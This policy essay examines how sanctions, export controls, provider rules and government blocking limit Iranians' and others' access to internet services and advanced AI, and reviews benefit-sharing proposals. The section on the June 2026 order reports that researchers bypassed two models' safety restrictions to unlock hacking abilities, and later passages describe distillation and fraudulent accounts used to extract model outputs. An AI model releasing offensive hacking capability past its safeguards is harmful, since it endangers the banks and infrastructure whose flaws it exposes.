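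OFAC's *General License D-2* still bars companies from supplying anyone on a US sanctions list. They also may not knowingly supply the Iranian government, except with certain services and software that are free to the general public. This exception is practical, since a company that offers free email cannot easily check whether each new user works for a ministry. D-2 also excludes commercial-grade internet connections and web hosting for businesses in Iran. An online shop in Isfahan therefore cannot use an American host under the licence, and may end up using an Iranian one that the state can monitor.

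### Why companies stayed away

The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Joint Statement* welcomed licence D-2 and urged Google, Apple, Amazon and Digital Ocean to start serving Iranians. It said companies had refused to provide even products that were "clearly legal under D1", the previous licence. Four months later, the National Iranian American Council complained that many technology companies were still holding back.

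Companies block Iranian users for reasons similar to those behind overcompliance by banks, since blocking every Iranian internet address is cheaper than working out which services the licences cover. Payment is also an obstacle. OFAC (2024) lets American banks process money for licensed services, but not by debiting or crediting an Iranian account. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal do not work in Iran, so a customer there usually cannot pay for a subscription that the company may lawfully sell.

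Apple does not let residents of Iran open the account they need to use its App Store, although US rules have allowed companies to offer app stores there for years. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) studied three unofficial Iranian stores that fill the gap. Of the 1,767 iPhone apps analysed, about 510 were not in Apple's own store, and many of these were essential for daily life in Iran. More than 180 apps contained code associated with piracy, so someone had probably altered them.

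To join one of these stores, a customer must give an Iranian phone number, an Iranian payment method and the phone's unique identifier. The store can therefore link the customer to a device and every app on it. Khanlari and Rahmati did not show that the stores pass this information to the police, but an Iranian business would find it hard to refuse a police request for it.

### GitHub's licence

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, blocked users in Iran in July 2019 because of US sanctions (The Next Web, *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months*, 2021). The company asked OFAC for its own licence rather than rely on its reading of the general licences. In January 2021, GitHub announced that OFAC had granted the licence (*Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). It covered public and private services, free and paid, for individuals and organisations.

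GitHub's published terms allow an Iranian university to open an account to work with its students. People on sanctions lists and certain government officials cannot use the site, and nobody may use it on the Iranian government's behalf. GitHub flags accounts that it thinks belong to excluded users and lets the account holders appeal. Paid plans are available in principle, but GitHub's outside payment processors may refuse money from Iran.

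So a large company could get permission and serve ordinary users without opening its service to the state. But Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) reports that foreign servers still stop students in Iran from fetching standard code libraries from GitHub. Under GitHub's policy they should have access, so some of the blocking may come from other companies involved in delivering the code.

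Other companies would now find it harder to follow GitHub's example. Under D-2, OFAC could license further services case by case, but it now applies a presumption of denial to applications concerning Iran. The general permission for communications seems to have survived the 2026 cuts. It was not among the five licences that OFAC suspended in August, and the licence named in the announcement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 8, 2026* (2026) concerned aircraft.

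### Whether the licence covers AI chatbots

Neither D-2 nor the 2024 rules that replaced it mention AI models or chatbots. D-2 authorises services "incident to the exchange of communications over the Internet". It introduces its examples with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive, and a company could argue that the authorisation covers chatbots.

The argument is strongest for translation, which D-2 names. In its guidance, OFAC also accepts office software such as word processors because it enables communication, and a chatbot that drafts letters does a similar job. But OFAC rejects payroll software, and a model that reads X-rays or writes computer code is no more closely tied to communication than payroll software is.

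General-purpose models do all of these things. When a company sells several programs as a bundle, OFAC requires each one to qualify separately. If OFAC treated a single model's abilities the same way, a general chatbot would not qualify, even though a translation app would. The doctor in the rural clinic might have another route, because D-2 covers cloud services that support other lawful trade, including the sale of medical devices. That would help more with a narrow diagnostic tool than with a general assistant.

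GitHub offers Iranians nearly all its other services but is cautious about Copilot, its AI programming assistant, which it says nobody may export to Iran without authorisation. Copilot's export classification should not be an obstacle, because it is 5D992.c, one of the two that D-2 accepts for software. OpenAI and other AI companies leave Iran off their lists of supported countries. No US licence clearly permits general AI chatbots in Iran, so a company that offered one under the communications rules would be taking a legal risk.

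If OFAC did accept chatbots as communications services, the exception for free products could let the Iranian government use the free versions too.

### How Iran cuts off the internet

Almost all traffic between Iran and the rest of the world passes through gateways run by two state bodies, the larger of which is the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. In the 2019 shutdown, operators partly withdrew the announcements that tell other networks how to reach Iranian addresses, which outside observers could see. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that in 2022 and 2026 the announcements mostly stayed in place and the gateways silently discarded the traffic. Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, lets banks and government services keep working while the outside world is unreachable.

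| Shutdown | Length | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, during the war with Israel | One to two weeks | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| January 2026, during mass protests | 17 days | The number of computers visible from abroad fell by 98% |
| March to May 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel | 86 days | The number fell to about 1% of normal |

The first figure comes from Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, and the other two from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka. Counts of visible computers are a poor guide to recovery. After each of the 2026 shutdowns, the counts rose to about 3.6 times the normal level, but when Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested the addresses, they found that equipment at the gateway was generating most of the replies and that about three million of the apparent computers did not exist.

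As people tried to get around the blocks, searches related to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is connecting to, rose by about 707 percent in June 2025, according to *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025). Aceto and colleagues report that such tools kept millions of Iranians partly connected that month. In January 2026 they stopped working, because a VPN still needs a connection through the gateway. More than 72,000 people downloaded Noghteha, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, in the first three days. Nobody had independently checked its security, so some protesters may have been trusting an unsafe app.

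When the state eased the January shutdown, it allowed access only to approved services, including Google search, Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X stayed blocked. Officials gave some businesses wider access through a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. Applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. The authorities can also use the registration to identify who is online.

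### Satellite internet

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypasses the gateway. A dish about the size of a pizza box sends data to a satellite overhead, which passes it to a ground station in another country, sometimes by way of other satellites. Iranian operators never handle the traffic, so they cannot filter it or cut it off.

The user still needs a terminal, electricity, a clear view of the sky and an active account. Starlink has no licence from Iran, so the terminals have to be smuggled in. Civil rights groups have helped bring in about 50,000 since 2022, according to press reports cited by Aceto and colleagues. That is roughly one for every 1,800 people, so if ten people shared each terminal, Starlink would reach about half of one percent of the population. Someone with a foreign bank card normally has to pay the subscription, although SpaceX waived the fee for Iranians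 in January 2026.

The greatest drawback for Starlink users is the danger of arrest. A law that Iran passed in 2025 punishes personal use with up to two years in prison, and more if a court finds a link to espionage. Foreign governments have made that accusation easier, because a family that bought a dish to call relatives abroad now owns the same equipment as a foreign agent might. The United States smuggled in thousands of terminals after the January protests, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports* (2026), a Reuters story. Iranian state media say that Israel has admitted smuggling them too, and PressTV's *Starlink* (2026) presents this as proof that the service threatens national sovereignty.

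The government also jams Starlink's signal. In January some areas at times lost up to 80 percent of the data sent over the service, but other connections were much less affected. Iran therefore exaggerated when it later claimed to have neutralised Starlink during the protests, a claim reported in Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). Hakamian's *Iran’s War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (2026), published on an Iranian opposition group's website, reports that in October 2026 Tehran summoned the ambassador of Norway, which represents Starlink's network at the UN telecommunications agency. Officials also promised to continue the crackdown, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026).

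On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collects accounts of the remark. Hakami was arguing for tighter control and had a reason to exaggerate, but his technical point is sound. Iran is still far from that situation, with one terminal for every 1,800 people.

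### Who gained

D-2's benefit to Iranians is hard to measure because Iran blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in the same week that OFAC issued it. A licence makes the most difference when the company providing a service is the only obstacle to access, which in early 2026 was true of some services but not others.

| Service | Iranian state | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Allowed | Open to Iranians |
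| ChatGPT | Allowed | Closed to Iranians |
| Apple's App Store | Allowed | No accounts for residents of Iran |
| Instagram | Blocked | Open to Iranians |

American companies could immediately have helped Iranians use ChatGPT and the App Store by changing their policies. But the Iranian government blocked Instagram, so Iranians could reach it only by evading the block, as many did. Khanlari and Rahmati cite a figure that more than 80 percent of Iranians use a VPN, which suggests that they value foreign services.

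When foreign companies withdraw from Iran, the state benefits, as do the domestic firms that replace them. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) argues that the missing services pushed Iranians towards domestic tools, which the state can monitor and censor. This is convincing, though Iran's own blocking also pushes people towards domestic tools, and nobody has separated the two effects. The security services can also monitor people who use foreign platforms by reading public posts or searching the phones of those they arrest. But they can read less when a foreign company encrypts private messages than when they can order an Iranian company to hand over its records.

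On 28 November 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Iran's military had used Starlink in attacks on American forces. A classified update described its use for command and control and to oversee attack drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Musk’s Starlink to support attacks on US forces*. SpaceX staff reportedly linked two unauthorised uses to Iran's war effort. The Pentagon told Reuters that it was not aware of such a report to the defence secretary's office.

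If the account is right, Iran's forces carried out attacks using the same kind of service that outsiders were smuggling in for protesters. Keeping terminals from the public might not have prevented the attacks, because an army needs only a few and can seize them from citizens or buy them in a neighbouring country. SpaceX can disconnect any terminal it identifies as military, much as an AI company can close an account. But Iranian users have to hide their identities to stay out of prison, which makes it harder for the company to tell them apart from a drone crew.

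## Who can use advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

Sanctions law, export controls, AI companies' own rules and blocking by local governments all keep people from using advanced AI. Iranians can face all four. American sanctions do not restrict most ordinary people in China, but the other three barriers still limit their access to the leading American models or chips.

### Who is shut out, and by what

Sanctions cover services as well as goods, so an American company needs permission to offer a chatbot in Iran. General License D-2 does not clearly give that permission. The American rules for Cuba contain a similar permission for internet communication, which OFAC widened in 2024. In October 2025 the EU banned its companies from providing AI services to Russia's government and businesses. The ban does not cover private individuals in Russia, but they still cannot open ordinary accounts with the main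 American providers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba among the places it serves. Excluding China is mostly the companies' choice, because American law has no general ban on selling AI services to Chinese customers.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. It stopped serving any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not support, wherever the customer operates. A Singapore firm 60 percent owned by a Chinese company lost access, while a Chinese student in London could keep her account, because the rule depends on who controls a company, not on personal nationality. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can oblige Chinese-controlled companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services.

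Some governments also block foreign AI themselves. China's internet filter blocks ChatGPT, so even if OpenAI opened its service to China, the hospital in Shanghai would still need a way past the filter. China also requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities before launching them. North Korea gives almost nobody access to the global internet. Iran, by contrast, let ChatGPT through when it eased its January 2026 shutdown.

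### The chip rules for China in late 2026

Export controls matter most for anyone who wants to train a large model or run one for many users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers them, began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It still bars exports of the most powerful American chips to China, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

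The rules are looser for chips one generation older. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the agency's presumption that it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who will use them, including remotely. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

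China's government then restricted the imports, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them, and did not explain why.

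The American government permits some H200 sales to China, the Chinese government limits them, and Nvidia is currently making none. Congress may tighten the rules further through three export-control bills, none of which is law yet. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, whatever the president decides.

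A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country. In May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But data centres with other owners could still import chips legally and rent them to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in a country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips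 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, counted across all the linked data centres that serve such companies. A start-up renting 20 chips to fine-tune a medical model would be far below the threshold, although an Iranian start-up would still need permission under sanctions law.

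The November rule also removed an export control on models' trained parameters. The Biden administration had introduced it in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration had never enforced it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, far more tightly than it had ever restricted chips. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most powerful widely available model, and Mythos 5 was a related model known for its ability to find flaws in computer code.

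On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as an export to that person's home country.

An AI provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location. These don't show nationality, since a user in Ohio may be an Iranian student and a user in Paris may be visiting from Texas. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone and left its other models available.

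The letter gave no details of the danger. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safety restrictions and use their full hacking abilities. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency raised the concerns.

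Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified a shutdown. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that no provider can yet fully prevent such misuse, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the order's legal basis, thought public reports of what the models could do gave the government some factual grounds for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

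The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

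The order made little difference to people in Tehran or Havana, who already had no authorised access. But it shows why governments find a broad cut-off harder to maintain than a narrow one. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, many of them Americans, and their complaints gave both the company and the government reasons to settle quickly. A provider loses very little by excluding Iranians, who have no representatives in Congress to complain to.

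### Whether remote use is an export

In its order, the Commerce Department assumed that letting a foreigner send questions to a model on an American server counts as exporting technology. This was a new position. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since.

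Mayer Brown points to other weaknesses in the order. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify the item. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

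The government's position is easier to defend on a narrower reading, which Mayer Brown also considers. If a model sends working attack code to a user abroad, something useful to a foreign army has left the country, even though the model has not. But this reading does not easily fit the order, which covered every answer, including recipes.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The November chip rule mostly doesn't raise this question, because it regulates the supply of chips to a data centre rather than the customer's remote use of them.

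The dispute over whether remote use counts as an export matters more for China than for Iran, because sanctions already require companies to get permission to serve Iranian customers. If remote use did count, the government could block China's access to American AI by regulation instead of leaving the decision to each company.

### Trusted partners

The June order also cut off America's allies. On 16 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the best American models despite the ban, according to three diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

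European governments wanted access partly for defence. Security experts feared that criminals could use a model like Mythos against banks, and no European bank had been able to use it to check its own systems for weaknesses. The most urgent reason for the scheme disappeared when the order was withdrawn two weeks later.

A list of trusted countries would exclude everyone in an adversarial state. A list of trusted organisations could in principle include a children's hospital in Shanghai, but somebody would have to vouch for the hospital, and it would have to accept checks by a foreign government. None of the diplomats suggested such an arrangement.

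### How access leaks

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's military, a label Alibaba is contesting in court. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says the sales were legal because the controls apply to particular places and entities, and Singapore is not a restricted location.

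OpenAI defended the sales. It blocks direct use from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them. It said "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google also stressed its safeguards, according to *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026). Anthropic's ownership rule would have excluded all three subsidiaries.

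The case for OpenAI's approach is that a known customer under supervision may be less of a risk than the same customer using a false name. One objection is that a subsidiary can pass on what it learns. Its engineers can collect a strong model's answers and use them to train a cheaper model of their own, a method called distillation. A provider can cut off users it suspects of distillation, as The News International reports one did with users linked to Alibaba, but it can't take back the answers they have already collected.

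Others hide who they are. A user in a blocked country can connect through a VPN, and resellers buy accounts abroad and charge customers in roubles or yuan. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, some through commercial resale networks. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If its figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a provider would probably have struggled to spot such accounts one at a time.

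Some chips also get past export controls. The AP story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In a separate case, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder and executives of the server maker Supermicro with helping to smuggle servers worth more than €2.5 billion, according to *AI in an iron grip*, an investigation by the independent Russian outlet The Insider. Nobody has published a reliable total for smuggled chips. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about how many chips had reached China, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examines what he left unanswered.

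Most of these routes are easier for those with money. A technology giant can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and a security ministry can pay a reseller in foreign currency, but a rural doctor can rarely do either. Company restrictions probably block ordinary users more effectively than they block determined states.

### Open-weight models in Iran, Russia and Cuba

People in sanctioned countries don't need an account to run an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family, and are some months behind the leading American models. China's government encourages the spread of Chinese models and has proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation.

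Hardware limits what people can do with a downloaded model. A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop. It can translate and summarise, but makes more mistakes than a large model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which need 671 gigabytes of fast memory at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill most of the memory on five of them. A Russian bank can afford that hardware, but it is almost certainly too expensive for a Cuban clinic.

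Companies in a sanctioned country can run or adapt a large model for other people there to use. For example, T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-pro language model on Qwen. People can also use DeepSeek's free app, though a Chinese company hosts it and controls access.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's share of the AI chatbot market in each country.

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
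|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |

These figures are shares of each country's AI use, and Cuba has little. Microsoft infers AI use largely from data that its own software collects, so it probably misses most models that people run privately. It also sells competing products. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people turned to Chinese models where American companies refuse to serve them. Iran's lower share is compatible with substantial use of American services through VPNs.

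DeepSeek is also popular with people who are free to choose other models. According to The Insider, the combined share of DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, in the usage sold on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, rose from 4 percent in January 2025 to 21 percent in June 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose them mainly for their low prices.

Open-weight models have a particular advantage in Iran because they can run offline. Someone who had downloaded one before the 86-day internet shutdown of 2026 could have used it throughout, as long as they had electricity. No hosted service could have offered that, even if OFAC had licensed it and Tehran had not objected.

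Iran's security ministry can download the same models, so a company that refuses to serve Iran withholds only the advantage its own model has over the best free one. For translating phone calls, that advantage is probably small, and the refusal mostly hurts doctors. For finding unknown flaws in foreign computer systems, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

### Whether AI strengthens autocracies

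The best-known evidence that AI helps autocrats concerns facial recognition rather than chatbots. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

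The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because more people protest on fine days and local officials can't control the weather. Good weather led to fewer additional protests in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more new software, including for commercial customers, so repression and innovation seem to have supported each other.

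Using the weather helps with one problem, but a city that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have hired more police, which would keep people at home too. The reports of unrest also came from news coverage, which may be sparser where the authorities are more watchful. The evidence that unrest leads cities to buy facial recognition is therefore stronger than the evidence that buying it prevents unrest.

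More recently, researchers have doubted that AI gives autocrats complete control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that the number of recorded protests in China has kept rising while surveillance has increased. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, and in 2022 protests against the COVID-19 lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Surveillance may also reduce the public trust the government depends on.

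The rise in protests does not refute *AI-tocracy*, because protests might have risen faster without the cameras, as Carrozza and colleagues accept. They also think surveillance works as intended in some respects. It has made anonymous organising much harder, and in Xinjiang the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores to control the Uyghur population.

Russia has put only some of its plans for AI surveillance into practice. The Insider reports that only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also ordered a system to read the media, identify opposition activists and predict protests, but the contractor could not get it to work. However, Russia's wiretapping system now transcribes phone calls automatically, and Russian facial-recognition software has turned up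 in Iran.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) reported that Chinese institutions were developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to help the state monitor what their speakers say. Much the same model could also be the basis for a better translator for Tibetan patients.

Carrozza and colleagues worry most about governments that are becoming more autocratic. China built its surveillance system over decades, using neighbourhood committees and local police as well as software. A government without that network can now buy much of the technology ready-made. This is their judgement from several countries' experience, not a measured effect, but it fits an earlier finding by Beraja and colleagues that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

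This evidence bears only indirectly on whether to give Iranians access to a chatbot. Facial recognition needs cameras, a database of faces and police who act on a match, and a general-purpose model supplies none of them. A language model would help most where a regime has more recordings and messages than its officers can review. Iran, Russia and China already have models for that work, so one more provider would probably add little unless its model was much better than theirs. There is hardly any direct evidence on what the strongest models of 2026 would add, and the older studies are not enough to tell.

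### What a provider can see, limit and withdraw

The forms of access differ greatly in how much control the provider keeps.

| Form of access | What the provider can see | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Questions, answers, payment details and apparent location | Users, topics and amount of use | All access, within hours |
| Rented chips | The customer and the computing time, but usually not the task | Customers and computing time | The chips, but not a model the customer has already trained and copied |
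| Exported chips | The first buyer | Buyer, type and number, before shipment | Only future sales, repairs and software updates |
| Open-weight model | Some of the downloads | Very little beyond the licence terms | Nothing |

A case from February 2026 shows the difference between hosted and open models. OpenAI banned a Chinese user who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Its investigators read the user's requests and found a hashtag that led them to material already online and to a network of hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The network was also using DeepSeek and Qwen, according to The Insider. OpenAI could not see that work directly or stop it, and the Chinese developers could not either if the network ran its own copies of the models.

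Exported chips are nearly as hard to supervise. Their software can reveal roughly where they are, but only if they connect to the internet. The Insider reports that authoritarian governments run surveillance systems on closed networks for that reason. A country that buys chips can also run any model on them, so a licence that limits them to weather forecasting is difficult to enforce after delivery.

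Hosted access gives a provider the most control, but the provider can restrict particular users only as well as it can identify them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening but could not tell foreigners from Americans. It would have at least as much trouble telling an Iranian nurse from an Iranian intelligence officer. More identity checks would help, but they could endanger the nurse if her government obtained the records.

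The power to withdraw a model also makes it less useful to those who depend on it. A clinic that relies on a hosted model for appointments, translations and records can lose all of them overnight because of a political dispute in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that the government can suspend their main products with little notice. For a hospital in a country that the US government already distrusts, a somewhat weaker model running on the hospital's own machine may be safer.

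## What benefit-sharing proposals offer to rival states

The main proposals for sharing AI's benefits seldom discuss hostile governments directly. They differ in who would qualify: everyone, coalition members, treaty signatories, or rivals that agree to hold back their own AI development.

### Promises to everyone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence "for the benefit of all". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company made no exception for people under hostile governments, but in the same sentence it promised to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". OpenAI could therefore cite that sentence to justify either serving Iranians or refusing to.

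Dennis and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has a similar mission, to "ensure AI benefits everyone". Both companies keep their chatbots out of Iran and mainland China, so people there will mostly benefit indirectly, for example if AI helps discover a drug that their hospitals can buy.

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would require companies' donations under it to "benefit humanity broadly". A trust, a global body or charities that send cash to individuals could distribute the money. If the donations came to $100 billion a year and were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person would get about $12. Iranians would be due $1.1 billion in total, and a charity would need permission under sanctions law to pay them. North Koreans would be due over $300 million, about five times the yearly cost of the fuel oil their country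 received in the 1990s. No charity can hand cash to individual North Koreans, so their share would have to go to their government or remain unpaid.

People in China would be due about $17 billion, which American voters might resent even if all of it reached poor villages. Governments already struggle to justify smaller transfers. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Companies can also change their minds. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

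The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The first, drafted by the United States, aims to close the gaps in AI "between and within countries". The second, drafted by China, calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing can present as a criticism of American export controls. The United States still co-sponsored it, which committed Washington to little because General Assembly resolutions don't oblige governments to lift sanctions or change their export laws. Later that year, UN members also agreed in the Global Digital Compact to refrain from internet shutdowns, but Iran has since imposed three long ones.

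### Benefits for members and signatories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure a lead in AI and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would also share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries in exchange for their support, an approach Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. The coalition would aim to isolate "our worst adversaries" until they are better off accepting the same deal as everyone else, which is to "give up competing with democracies" in exchange for the benefits.

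Under Amodei's plan, a rival gets an offer last and has to accept it from a position of weakness. Amodei gives no date for the offer, so ordinary people in the rival country could wait many years. He hopes AI could help dissidents inside dictatorships if their rulers cannot block it, but Iran's internet shutdowns suggest this would be difficult with a hosted model.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, also from 2024, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems. Sharing would help compensate states for the burden of regulation. Members would also control exports of chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting them. Since membership depends on following the rules, a dictatorship with strict AI safety laws might qualify in principle. If a country stayed outside, both its government and its clinics would lose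 access to chips and cloud computing.

In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning all other advanced AI development. The consortium would distribute the benefits "equitably among signatories". The paper does not address whether the ban is politically feasible.

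A hostile state could qualify for MAGIC's benefits by signing the treaty and obeying the ban. North Korea would give up very little, because it has no frontier AI companies, while China would give up a great deal. The offer is therefore most attractive to the rivals whose signatures matter least. Because benefits would be shared among governments, a regime would probably receive whatever the consortium intended for its people.

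The Oxford framework of December 2025, by Adan and colleagues, covers non-proliferation, technology transfer and the redistribution of economic gains. It focuses on the "Global Majority", a term that usually covers Africa, Asia and Latin America, and so includes Iran and Cuba. Its abstract does not mention sanctions. Its aims of technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict in a hostile state, because a shipment of chips to Tehran might spread a dangerous capability.

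### Offers to rivals in return for restraint

A leading country could also offer its rivals benefits in return for holding back. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with "competitor states" on restricted terms, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Dennis and colleagues expect such programmes to face greater political and security problems than other kinds of benefit sharing.

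In such a deal, a rival might agree to stop developing certain dangerous systems and to stop stealing American models. In return it might get money, new medicines or narrow AI tools that are better for defence than attack, such as software that detects disease outbreaks. The United States could reduce the risk further by offering older models on its own servers. But Dennis and colleagues warn that removing the capabilities most relevant to national security would be hard, and that the remaining capabilities might be of limited use.

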